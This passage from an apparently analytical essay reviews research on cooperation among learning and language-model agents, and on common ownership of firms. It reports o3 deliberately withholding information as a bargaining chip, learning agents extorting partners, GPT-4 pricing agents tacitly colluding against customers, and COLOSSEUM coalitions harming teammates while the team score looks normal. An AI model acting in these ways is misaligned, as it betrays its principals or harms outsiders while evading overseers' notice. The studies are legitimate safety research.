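However, the method requires the agents to follow its rules. In the example, the refuser loses 3 only because it reports its reward of 0. If it did not report it, it would keep its whole gain. Programmers can build the reporting into agents they control, but separate companies would have to agree to it and check each other's figures.

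### Games too complex to learn

Even agents whose interests coincide may not find the best result. In *Unlearnable Games and "Satisficing" Decisions* (2024), Garnier-Brun, Benzaquen and Bouchaud modelled a large group of agents that repeatedly choose between two options, such as raising or cutting production. Each agent's payoff depends on everyone else's choices, and fixed random numbers determine whether each pair of agents gains or loses by making the same choice.

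In the version most favorable to cooperation, each agent affects a partner exactly as much as the partner affects it. A change that raises one agent's payoff then raises the total by twice as much, so self-interest never conflicts with the common good. Yet the learners averaged about 1.40, below the best possible average of 1.53. They got stuck in arrangements that no agent could improve alone, although several could have done so by changing together. The two drivers who habitually took the far roads had the same problem on a smaller scale.

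Learning got worse as the agents' effects on each other became less equal. Beyond a certain point, their choices never settled, even though the rules of the game stayed the same. Agents that reacted too strongly to their latest rewards also tended to cycle through the same choices. But a small amount of randomness raised the average payoff by helping the group leave poor arrangements. A similar effect may explain why departments in the simulated hospital did better when they didn't always take their preferred action.

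Garnier-Brun and colleagues then added a common component to every agent's reward, which was higher when the agent chose what most of the others chose. In a large group where any two agents affected each other equally, this made no difference to learning up to a strength of 1. Above that, the agents began to favour the same option. When the component was much stronger, almost all of them favoured the same option, and the game became easy to learn.

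This threshold is low compared with the random effects. In a group of 256 agents, a common component of strength 1 adds only 1/256 to the effect of every other agent's choice, while the random effects are typically about 1/16. The random effects largely cancel out, but the common ones all push in the same direction, so a component that is tiny for any one pair can change what the group does.

The result applies to a special kind of overlap, in which everyone benefits from doing the same thing, as when drivers choose which side of the road to use. Hospital departments are often in a different position, because one may need to admit more patients while another admits fewer. With a common reward, they would have the same goal but would still need to decide how to divide the work.

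### Cooperation without shared rewards

Agents can also learn to cooperate when they have no share in each other's rewards. Meulemans and colleagues studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises the other's by 2. In a single round, each agent would have to give the other more than a third of its reward before cooperating was in its own interest. In repeated play, they can cooperate by each copying the other's last move, so that an agent that refuses to cooperate is refused in the next round. This is an equilibrium, but ordinary independent learners rarely find it.

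Meulemans and colleagues trained agents to maximize only their own rewards while taking their partners' learning into account. An ordinary learner considers only the current game, but a learning-aware agent remembers a long series of games, so it can discover that refusing to cooperate now teaches its partner to refuse later.

The learning-aware agents learned to extort ordinary learners. They cooperated just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for their partners, while keeping most of the benefit for themselves. But when two agents that had learned to extort played each other, both became cooperative. Each rewarded the other for cooperating more, and neither could force the other into an unfair deal.

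Training groups that contained both learning-aware agents and ordinary learners reliably learned to cooperate. Those made up only of learning-aware agents kept refusing to cooperate, because without ordinary learners to observe, they could not discover that their own behaviour could change a partner's.

The same pattern appeared in a simplified two-player version of Cleanup, in which agents can also temporarily freeze each other. Learning-aware agents that trained in mixed groups divided the cleaning more evenly than agents trained with other methods, and froze each other less often. Ordinary learners did more than their share of the cleaning when they played with a learning-aware agent, but still earned more than they did with agents trained with the other methods.

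When agents with overlapping interests cooperate in a repeated game, the overlap may be responsible, but they may also have learned that cooperation brings cooperation in return. To tell which is responsible, researchers could train the same agents with and without shared rewards, while keeping their memories, messages and training partners the same. Perera and colleagues' households learned to take turns without receiving any of each other's savings, which shows that agents can learn to cooperate without shared rewards.

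Reciprocity is harder to sustain when agents can't see who has helped them. If two hospital departments exchange patients every day, each can notice when the other stops accepting transfers. An insurer that gains a healthy new member usually can't tell whether a rival's prevention programme kept that person well, so it can rarely reciprocate.

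## Language-model agents told to serve the group

Unlike an agent that learns from rewards as it acts, an agent built on a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, has usually finished training before anyone uses it. It takes its goal from a prompt, the text it reads before acting. If the prompt promises $1,000 for helping a colleague, the agent receives no money, and the promise matters only if the model takes it into account. The agent might therefore ignore a stake large enough to make a reward-trained agent cooperate, or it might cooperate with no stake at all because the prompt tells it to.

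### A company where sharing is free

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested whether instructions are enough to make agents cooperate when they lose nothing by helping. Ten copies of the same model work for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. Each starts with some of 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and always has two tasks to finish. Each task requires four particular pieces and earns $10,000 for the agent that completes it. A public directory lists who holds each piece, so agents know whom to ask. Agents keep a copy of any piece they send, and can send as many pieces as they like in a turn. Every agent's prompt includes instructions to maximise the system's overall revenue and to cooperate with the others.

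An agent's own payoff is

R = r × (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₀)

where r is the $10,000 and each x is the number of tasks the agent submits in that round. The group's payoff, W, is the sum of the ten agents' R. Suppose one agent needs a last piece and a colleague sends it. The recipient's R and the group's W both rise by $10,000, while the sender's R stays the same. It would also have stayed the same if the sender had refused. In the terms of the sharing game, the sender has no stake and pays no cost, so it sits exactly on the threshold. A selfish agent would be indifferent, and an agent that followed its instructions would always send. Yadav and colleagues call this difference the "instruction-utility gap".

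The researchers compared the models with a simple program that requests everything it needs, sends everything others request and submits each task as soon as it can. The program completed 204 tasks. Besides counting completed tasks, the researchers measured how many messages each task took, how evenly the agents shared the revenue, how often a request brought a truthful reply, and how often agents submitted a task once they had all four pieces.

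### Unwilling or unable

A low score could mean that agents refused to share or that they were bad at the job. To separate these explanations, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition, the software asked for every missing piece, and the agents decided whether to send it. In the other, the software answered every request truthfully, so the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their work. The table shows the tasks completed as a percentage of the program's 204. All eight models date from 2025.

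| Model | Unaided | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly had trouble asking for information. It did well when the software made the requests and badly when it had to make them itself. OpenAI's o3 showed the opposite pattern, and Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini withheld information. Even moderate withholding sharply reduces the number of completed tasks, because each task needs four pieces of information. If each request has a 60 per cent chance of success, all four succeed only 13 per cent of the time.

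The evidence that o3-mini was withholding is weak, however. Automating its requests should have helped, but its output fell by two thirds. The share of requests it answered fell from 95 to 77 per cent, and the share of tasks it submitted, out of those it could, fell from 95 to 61 per cent. Failing to submit its own finished work isn't withholding, so the number of automatic requests may have overwhelmed it.

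There is better evidence that o3 withheld information on purpose. The prompt asked agents to write down private thoughts, and Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of them for phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage. Such phrases appeared in 39 per cent of o3's thoughts, 8 per cent of GPT-5-mini's, 0.1 per cent of o3-mini's, and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. In one, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". A keyword search can't show that these thoughts caused the behaviour, but o3 also answered only 60 per cent of requests when unaided.

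Bargaining could make sense for an agent that wanted to raise its own revenue. Withholding gains nothing if the others would act the same anyway, but over 20 rounds it might lead a colleague to reply sooner in order to get something back. The prompt may have encouraged bargaining by showing each agent a board with everyone's revenue. An agent that cared only about total revenue would still have had no reason to bargain, because delay lowers the total.

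The paper's title refers to the lack of a clear relationship between a model's general ability and its score. The correlation was 0.16, but eight models are too few to rule out a strong relationship in either direction. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) compared eleven models, including GPT-4o mini and GPT-5, and found that the weakest lost about half their success rate when they had to coordinate, while stronger models lost less.

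### Instructions, bonuses and hidden scores

Yadav and colleagues tried three remedies. The first gave agents explicit instructions to request everything they needed, send what others requested, and submit at once. The second paid an agent $1,000 for each piece it sent. The third hid colleagues' revenues, public system messages and the agent's own earlier thoughts. The table again shows percentages of 204 tasks.

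| Model | Unaided | Explicit instructions | Bonus | Hidden revenues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 81 | 80 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 69 | 62 | 55 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 63 | 60 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 82 | 67 | 58 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 77 | 67 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 37 | 33 | 32 |
| o3 | 17 | 31 | 49 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 10 | 7 | 12 |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output. GPT-5-mini gained more from explicit instructions, although it had seemed able to do the work but unwilling to share. Perhaps it hadn't understood that maximising the group's revenue meant answering every request. Hiding revenues helped several models but may have hurt Claude Sonnet 4, whose results in that condition varied widely.

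The bonus is the only condition in which helping others directly raised an agent's own payoff, but it doesn't really test overlapping interests. Unlike a stake, it paid for sending a piece whether or not the recipient could use it. An agent that sent ten useless pieces would earn $10,000, as much as for completing a task. With the bonus, Gemini 2.5 Pro sent 126 truthful pieces for every 100 requests, up from 108. The extra sending was harmless because it was free. If sending had a cost, the bonus would encourage waste, like paying a hospital for each treatment instead of giving it a share of the savings.

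Experimenters could test a real stake by giving senders a tenth of the revenue from each task that used their information, then varying that fraction. They would also have to show that the money itself mattered, since a prompt that offers $1,000 for sending information also draws attention to sending it. Offering some agents a one-cent bonus would help separate the two effects.

Removing the conflict of interest didn't guarantee cooperation. Every agent had the same stated goal and nothing to lose by helping, but five of the eight models completed less than half as much as the simple program. In Dafoe and colleagues' terms, this is a vertical failure, because the agents didn't do what their one principal wanted. The result is little evidence about agents that serve different principals.

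Even when agents follow instructions to serve the group, they may not all benefit. In *The Energy Society* (2026), a simulation in which agents need energy to survive, a shared goal led agents to attempt more hard jobs in five of six experiments. But the smaller agents gave energy to the larger ones and, in many settings, also took on more of the hard jobs.

### Changing the size of the stake

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) varied a stake directly. In one of its games, each player can keep a unit or put it into a pool. The researchers multiply the pool and divide it equally among all the players. A contributor gets back between 0.4 and 0.8 of its own unit, so in a single round it always loses by contributing. Copies of the same model played for 200 rounds, and the prompt gave a 99 per cent chance of another round after each one, so cooperation could benefit the players in the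 long run.

Liu and colleagues tested seven families of openly available models, each at three stages of training. The models had at most about 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems have. The table shows how often agents contributed when they could see the last 40 rounds.

| Stage of training | Stake 0.4 | Stake 0.5 | Stake 0.6 | Stake 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only to predict text | 57% | 57% | 59% | 60% |
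| Then trained on example answers | 34% | 35% | 39% | 43% |
| Then trained on preferences or rewards | 31% | 36% | 39% | 42% |

Doubling the stake raised contributions by about 10 percentage points in the models with further training, with no sudden jump. This fits repeated play, where the stake matters even below the one-round threshold. The models trained only to predict text contributed more but hardly responded to the stake. An agent choosing at random would contribute half the time, so their higher rate may reflect inattention to the payoffs more than generosity.

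The results were similar when players took from a common resource. As the private advantage of taking more increased, the share of choices in which fully trained agents showed restraint fell from 24 to 20 per cent. The same models did much better in a version of the stag hunt, joining the shared project at least 70 per cent of the time, even when the reward for success was only 5 per cent higher than for staying out. But training on a common reward can weaken this coordination. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that a model trained on collective rewards chose the stag 98 per cent of the time early in training but only 56 per cent later, as it reasoned more about the safety of the guaranteed payoff.

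Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested commercial models with a game about a shared danger. Six players start with 40 units each and can pay 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, they keep whatever they have left. If it doesn't, they all lose their savings with probability p. Splitting the target equally costs each player 20 and leaves them with 20. If nobody pays, each player ends with an average of 40(1 − p), so the group should pay only if p is above one half. When p is zero, players lose nothing by missing the target, so paying helps nobody.

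With the ordinary prompt, four of the five models paid roughly an equal share at every positive level of risk, and four also paid when there was no risk. Huynh and colleagues then used more neutral wording and told each agent that only its own final cash mattered. The table shows the average payment per player.

| Model | No risk, ordinary prompt | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
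|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| Best for the group on average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Stating the goal stopped most of the pointless payments at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from paying little at low risk to paying a full share at high risk. A player who strongly dislikes risk might reasonably pay when the risk is 10 per cent, but no attitude to risk explains paying when it is zero. When Huynh and colleagues asked separately which strategy earned more at a given level of risk, GPT-5.6 Luna and the Claude and Gemini models usually answered correctly, yet with the ordinary prompt they paid about the same amount at low and high risk.

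Most of these agents still cooperated when their interests no longer overlapped. An observer who saw only the high-risk games would probably have concluded that the overlap was the reason they cooperated. Their habit of paying an equal share was also fragile. Qwen3-235B players usually stopped paying in the last round, so their groups reached the target in only 2 per cent of games. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players always reached it, but when a Qwen player replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games.

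### Negotiators who overlook a common interest

Agents that do respond to their interests still have to notice where those interests coincide. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents five issues to settle in an employment offer or a supply contract. Each agent had a private table showing how many points it would earn from each outcome. The two sides' interests conflicted on some issues, but on one they both wanted the same thing. For example, an employer and a new employee might both prefer an early start date and would only have to find out that they agreed.

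The agents agreed in 96 per cent of 160 negotiations, but 77 per cent of the deals missed the best outcome on the issue where both sides wanted the same thing. Deals drawn at random from those acceptable to both sides would have included that outcome about as often. On average, the agents' deals lost a fifth of the value that the two sides could have had together. Allowing agents to mislead the other side made little difference, so deception was not the main cause.

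Li and colleagues then had a model read the finished conversations and guess the other side's priorities. Changing only the model's own table of points shifted its guesses about the other side's top priority by 15 percentage points, so it was partly attributing its own priorities to the other side. Li and colleagues refer only to "two model families", so their results can't be tied to a particular generation.

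*From Chats to Markets* (2026) found a similar problem when it tested models as buyers and sellers on 160 tasks. Claude's deals came within 5 per cent of the highest possible combined gain in 21 per cent of tasks, and GPT-5.4's did so in 15 per cent. Only about 8 per cent of each model's deals were both efficient and fair.

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, varied how far two parties' interests diverged. An adviser sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a client, who then picks a number. The client wants to match the true number, while the adviser wants the client to pick the true number plus b. When b is zero, their interests coincide and the adviser can tell the truth. When b is 0.12, game theory predicts that the adviser can credibly reveal only whether the number is above or below 0.26. The client then picks the middle of the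 range, 0.13 or 0.63. An adviser who sees 0.26 wants the client to pick 0.38, which is equally far from 0.13 and 0.63, so the adviser has no reason to lie.

When b was 0.12, the models revealed much more than the theory predicts. Their messages scored 0.815 on a scale from 0 (nothing revealed) to 1 (everything revealed), compared with a predicted 0.183. When interests coincided, they scored 0.996. The models usually reported the true number plus b, so a client could recover the true number by subtracting b. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. The tests covered eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, but the averages exclude one older model that often ignored the required format.

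Payoffs therefore predict the behaviour of language models poorly, since models can share either less or more information than their payoffs would suggest. In the imaginary company, o3 withheld information even though sending it was free. As an adviser, GPT-5.5 shared information clearly even though its stated payoff favoured keeping it vague.

### How far the results carry

Small changes to a prompt can greatly change how much a model pays. When Huynh and colleagues reworded their prompt without changing the rules, Grok 4.20's average payment fell from 35 to 21. When they deleted two hints about splitting the cost equally, Qwen3-235B's average payment rose from 18 to 35. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid 20 every time. An experiment with only one prompt can't show whether a model's payments depend on the wording.

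The models may also recognise a famous game and repeat what they have read about it. Huynh and colleagues' ordinary prompt named the game. Removing the name and the moral language changed little for most of the models, but an equal split was still easy to work out from the numbers. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that people cooperate in 20 to 50 per cent of choices in prisoner's dilemma experiments, while each of its twelve models either cooperated far more often or never did. Yadav and colleagues' imaginary company has the advantage of being less familiar.

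Longer games can give different results. When Yadav and colleagues extended their game from 10 rounds to 30, o3's output rose from 15 to 25 per cent of the simple program's. DeepSeek-R1 produced 76 per cent over 10 rounds, less than half over 20 and 68 per cent over 30, which suggests that a few runs give only a rough estimate. With 20 agents instead of 10, DeepSeek-R1 fell to about 20 per cent. Liu and colleagues found that when agents saw the last 40 rounds instead of the last two, cooperation fell by 8 to 11 percentage points in models with further training.

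Some tendencies persist across models. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) repeated an earlier study of the prisoner's dilemma with newer models and found the same cooperative bias in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. But the failures in the imaginary company differed sharply even between models released in the same year, so the scores of o3 or GPT-5-mini don't reliably predict those of their successors. The experiment would be easy to repeat with current models, and a version that gave agents a real share of one another's revenue would test the effect of overlapping interests much more directly.

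## When agents' shared interests harm outsiders

When two rival firms cooperate to keep prices high, their customers are outsiders, because the firms' decisions affect them but neither firm's objective includes their interests. The taxpayers who funded the premium subsidies in MAFE-Health were in the same position.

### Two firms that care about each other's profit

Suppose two firms sell the same product and have no costs. Each chooses how much to produce, and the price is 1 minus their total output. If each produces 0.3, for example, the price is 0.4 and each earns 0.12. Now suppose that each firm maximises its own profit plus w times its rival's, so that a larger w means more overlap between them. If their outputs are q₁ and q₂, the first firm maximises

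(q₁ + wq₂) × (1 − q₁ − q₂)

and its best choice satisfies 1 − 2q₁ − (1 + w)q₂ = 0. The firms are identical, so each produces 1/(3 + w). The table shows the results. Consumers' surplus is the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they actually pay, and total welfare adds this to the firms' profit.

| w | Price | Joint profit | Consumers' surplus | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
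| 0 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.444 |
| 0.5 | 0.429 | 0.245 | 0.163 | 0.408 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

As w rises from 0 to 1, the firms gain 0.028 and their customers lose 0.097. Some of the customers' loss goes to the firms, but the rest benefits nobody, because some people who would have bought the product at the lower price now go without it. Cooperation therefore leaves both firms better off than self-serving behaviour does, but it reduces the combined total for firms and customers.

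Unlike in the sharing game, the overlap does not have to reach a threshold to have an effect, because these firms can adjust their output by degrees. Even a w of 0.1 raises the price by about 6 per cent. At a w of 0.5, the firms make more than four fifths of their possible gain.

### Airlines with the same shareholders

A real firm might care about a rival's profit because the same investors own shares in both, which is called common ownership. Suppose an investment fund owns half of each of two airlines, and a different founder owns the other half of each. If managers weigh shareholders' interests by the number of shares they hold, each airline should value a dollar of its rival's profit at 50 cents (w = 0.5), because only half of its shares belong to an investor who benefits from that profit.

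The fund could own much less and have the same effect or a larger one. If it owns 5 per cent of each airline and thousands of small investors own the rest, the usual formula gives each small investor so little influence that w comes close to 1. The formula may greatly overstate the fund's power over the managers.

In *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2017) tested whether common ownership affects air fares. They combined a 10 per cent sample of US airline tickets from 2001 to 2014 with airline ownership records. For each route and quarter, they took every pair of competing airlines, multiplied their market shares by the weight that each should put on the other's profit, and added up the results. If two airlines each have half of a route and a weight of 0.5, the total is 0.25, or 2,500 points on the scale that competition authorities use for market concentration.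 The average in 2014 was also about 2,500. Under US guidelines at the time, a merger was presumed to increase market power if it added more than 200 points in a highly concentrated market.

They then looked at how fares changed on each route as common ownership changed, allowing for fuel costs, competition from low-cost airlines and other influences. Fares on the average route were about 3 to 7 per cent higher than they would have been under separate ownership.

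Investors might have bought shares in several airlines because they expected fares to rise. To address this possibility, Azar and colleagues used BlackRock's 2009 purchase of another fund manager, Barclays Global Investors. The purchase combined two large portfolios, which increased common ownership more on some routes than on others. Airlines were a small part of both portfolios, so expectations about fares are unlikely to have motivated the deal. Using this test, they estimated that common ownership as a whole made fares 10 to 12 per cent higher, and that the purchase itself added about half a per cent.

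Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022), in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, argue that the link between common ownership and fares is probably spurious. The measure of common ownership includes market shares, which change when an airline cuts its fares and attracts passengers, even if nobody trades its stock. The correlation with fares disappeared when they fixed the market shares and let only ownership vary, but it was large when they combined the true market shares with made-up ownership. At least one major airline was also bankrupt in half of the quarters studied, and the correlation became much weaker if they assumed that shareholders of a bankrupt airline lose control of it or their claim on its profits.

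In *A Refutation of “Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects”* (2022), Azar and colleagues reply that the market shares in this test were not really fixed. If two airlines each had half of a route and one left, the test set the departing airline's share to zero but left the other's at a half. The measure of common ownership therefore fell whenever an airline left a route, even if no stock had changed hands. Azar and colleagues built a new measure from changes in ownership alone, using only airlines that served the route in two successive quarters. Higher values of this measure were associated with higher fares, and the estimated effect was larger than in their original study.

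The reply refutes the main objection, but it doesn't prove that common ownership causes higher fares. Azar and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons over time can't establish this, because investors may be responding to expected fares. BlackRock's purchase is better evidence of causation, but it is a single event. The two sides also still disagree about bankruptcies. Creditors usually take over the shareholders' claims on a bankrupt airline, and Azar and colleagues object that their critics assumed nobody took over these claims.

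### Evidence from other industries

*Common Ownership* (Ederer and Tecu, 2025) reviews the research that followed. Tecu co-wrote the airline study, but the review includes results on both sides. Hospitals and seed companies seem to charge more when they share owners. Makers of generic drugs are less likely to enter a market when they share owners with the company that sells the branded version. One study found that banks with common owners pay less interest on deposits, but another found no significant relationship. Breakfast cereal prices are more consistent with each company maximising its own profit, though the companies might give their rivals' profits a small weight.

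The broadest evidence against an effect comes from the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a research and advocacy group whose members include leaders from finance and business. *New Committee Study Finds No Relationship Between Common Ownership and Prices* (2025) covers 52 US industries from 2000 to 2023 and finds no statistically significant positive relationship in any of them. The committee concludes that its findings "strongly refute" the idea that common ownership raises prices. That conclusion is too strong because, if the estimates are imprecise, they could easily fail to detect an effect of 3 to 7 per cent, like the one in the airline study.

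Critics also ask how a fund could influence prices, since its staff don't set air fares. In *The Strategies of Anticompetitive Common Ownership*, Hemphill and Kahan conclude that most of the proposed mechanisms are implausible or lack significant empirical support. A later study that Ederer and Tecu describe supports one possible mechanism, executive pay. A rise in common ownership from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with a 10.5 per cent weaker link between a chief executive's wealth and the firm's performance. Executives who gain less from beating their rivals may compete less hard, even if no investor asks them to.

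If firms do act on their owners' overlapping interests, the cost to consumers could be very large. In *A Tale of Two Networks*, Ederer and Pellegrino (2025) modelled competition among all US listed companies and estimated that in 2021 common ownership raised profits by $1.133 trillion and reduced consumer surplus by $2.399 trillion, more than twice as much. The estimated loss in total welfare ranges from 3.5 to 13.2 per cent, depending on the assumed influence of shareholders over managers. However, the model assumes, rather than tests, that common ownership affects firms' decisions.

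Common ownership can also benefit outsiders. A firm often can't stop other firms from learning from its inventions, so it has too little reason to do the research. Owners who hold shares in all of these firms gain whichever firm uses the invention. Ederer and Tecu report that common ownership is associated with more innovation when firms use similar technology, but with less when they sell similar products. The effect on outsiders therefore depends on whether the firms mainly learn from each other's inventions or compete for the same customers.

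### Investors who own a slice of everything

The best argument in defence of the largest fund managers is that they own part of almost every listed company. An investor who owned only airlines would want higher fares. But expensive flights raise other companies' travel costs and leave passengers with less to spend elsewhere, so an investor who owns a slice of the whole economy, called a universal owner, bears some of the damage. A universal owner should want every company to stop doing anything that costs other companies more than it earns the company itself. Olson described a similar "encompassing interest" in a ruler who paid for roads because he received a share of the whole country's income.

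Azar and Vives (2025), in *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, work out what this implies for prices. In their model, when one industry produces more, its own prices fall relative to everyone else's, so profits in other industries are worth more. A firm's markup, the part of its price above cost, is proportional to

s + (1 − s)w − v

where s is the firm's market share, w is the weight it puts on its rivals' profits and v is the weight it puts on profits in other industries. For one of two equal firms, s is 0.5. Without any common ownership, the expression equals 0.5. If the firms' owners overlap only within the industry, with w at 0.5, it rises to 0.75. If v is also 0.5, it falls to 0.25. When both weights are 1 it is zero, so complete overlap across the whole economy would bring prices down to cost.

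The result depends on firms being able to hire as many workers as they want at a fixed wage. If they can't, common owners may also gain when firms hold wages down. Ederer and Tecu cite evidence that common ownership lowers average earnings at employers in the same local labour market. In that case, workers would be the outsiders who are harmed.

Azar and Vives tested their model on air fares from 2001 to 2019, using shareholdings to calculate how much weight each airline's shareholders should want it to give other companies' profits. At the end of 2014, for example, United's shareholders should have wanted it to value a dollar of American's profit at 53 cents and a dollar earned by large companies outside the industry at 31 cents. As the model predicts, fares were higher when airlines shared more owners with each other and lower when they shared more owners with companies in other industries.

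At the average weights of 0.41 and 0.34, one set of their estimates implies that common ownership within the industry raises fares by about 6.5 per cent and that ownership across industries lowers them by about 5 per cent. The net increase is about 1.6 per cent, though on some routes the combined effect is to lower fares. Shareholdings by the three largest fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, were associated with slightly lower fares overall.

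This is encouraging for universal owners, but the two kinds of common ownership are hard to tell apart. Their correlation is 0.90, because a fund that buys more of the whole market also buys more of every airline. The weights also describe what shareholders should want rather than what managers do.

Even an ideal universal owner would care only about harm to the companies it owns. Suppose a factory saves 10 by polluting a river. If this costs other companies 15, an investor who owns the same fraction of every company wants the pollution to stop. But if it costs other companies 5 and people living by the river 30, the investor gains from the pollution. Some of those people may own shares, but that fully protects them only if everyone holds the same stake in the companies, and many people own no shares.

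Outsiders can also have conflicting interests. In 2024, Texas and several other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that the three firms had used their shares in competing coal companies to make the companies produce less. In August 2025 the court refused to dismiss the case. If the allegations are true, customers paid more for coal, but people exposed to its pollution may have benefited.

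### Pricing agents that avoid competing

Firms can also keep prices high without a stake in each other's profits, if they meet often enough. In the two-firm example with w at 0, each firm earns 0.111 per round when they compete. If each instead limits its output to 0.25, each earns 0.125. A firm that cheats can earn 0.141 once, but its rival may then compete in every later round. A firm then gains nothing overall by cheating if the chance of another round is at least about 53 per cent.

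Software that sets prices may collude without being told to. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes a simulated market in which two firms each left their pricing to a language model. The agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each could see both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself, but could not message the other agent. Each had instructions to maximise its firm's long-run profit, with no mention of cooperating with the other firm.

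The researchers ran GPT-4 21 times with each of two versions of the prompt. In one, they repeated that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability. In the other, they noted that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Prices settled above the competitive level with both versions, but they were higher with the first, and the firms' combined profits came close to a monopolist's. Fish and colleagues report that their results also hold with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

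To find out why, the researchers searched the agents' written plans. Most sentences that mentioned a price war were about avoiding one. The researchers then reran the simulation from an early round after replacing an agent's notes with a sentence, such as a warning against drastic price cuts. The agent set substantially higher prices, so its notes influence what it charges. But only 239 of about 88,000 sentences mentioned price wars, so there may be other explanations. The agents also tended to match each other's price cuts and increases over several rounds, which is how firms would sustain high prices in the repeated game.

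Agents can also avoid competing by selling different products. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that could each sell several products divided the market between them.

These agents serve their own firms well, so aligning them better with those firms would not help customers, and neither would separating the firms' owners. According to Fish and colleagues, Delta and Virgin Atlantic have already adopted generative AI for pricing. A firm may not know why its agent charges what it does, but competition authorities are unlikely to accept that as a defence. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

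### Coalitions inside a team

The outsiders can also be members of the same team. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents a common task and studied whether some of them would form a coalition that benefited themselves and harmed the rest. In one of the three environments, several agents each run a hospital department and schedule its patients, while another agent, the provisioner, distributes supplies. The team's score rises when patients finish treatment quickly and falls when supplies run out.

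The researchers measure the harm to the whole team by its regret, which is how far its score falls short of the best possible. They also calculate each agent's regret, which is how much more reward it could have earned if it alone had acted differently. The coalition's advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of its members. If the members could each have earned 1 more and the others 4 more, the advantage is 3. Because the measure is relative, it can also rise when the others do worse and the coalition gains nothing. A language model also rates the agents' messages for signs of collusion.

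In the main experiment, two agents received a private channel but no instruction to collude. The coalition's advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models tested, which Nakamura and colleagues describe as unprompted collusion. But if the channel had no effect and the advantage was equally likely to rise or fall, it would rise in 11 or more models about a third of the time. The rating of the messages rose by at least one point out of five in only two models. The private channel also gave the two agents an extra chance to coordinate, which could help them even if they didn't intend to harm the others. When the two agents were told to maximise their joint reward, the advantage rose in 15 models, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

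In the hospital, the result depended heavily on who was in the coalition. When a coalition included the provisioner and pursued its own reward, its members did well and the team's regret was about the same as with honest agents, so someone who looked only at the team's score would have seen nothing wrong. Coalitions of only departments had fewer ways to help themselves, and when they tried, they sometimes lowered the team's score noticeably. Coalitions with the provisioner could also do the most damage when told to sabotage the team.

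Nakamura and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring powerful agents such as the provisioner more closely. They also found that auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims each significantly reduced collusion. But these safeguards protect the team's objective, which may differ from the patients' interests. The scoring formula gives a hospital 15 points for every unit of supplies it sends to another hospital, whether or not anyone there needs it. Two hospitals could raise the team's score by exchanging supplies that neither will use, without helping any patient.
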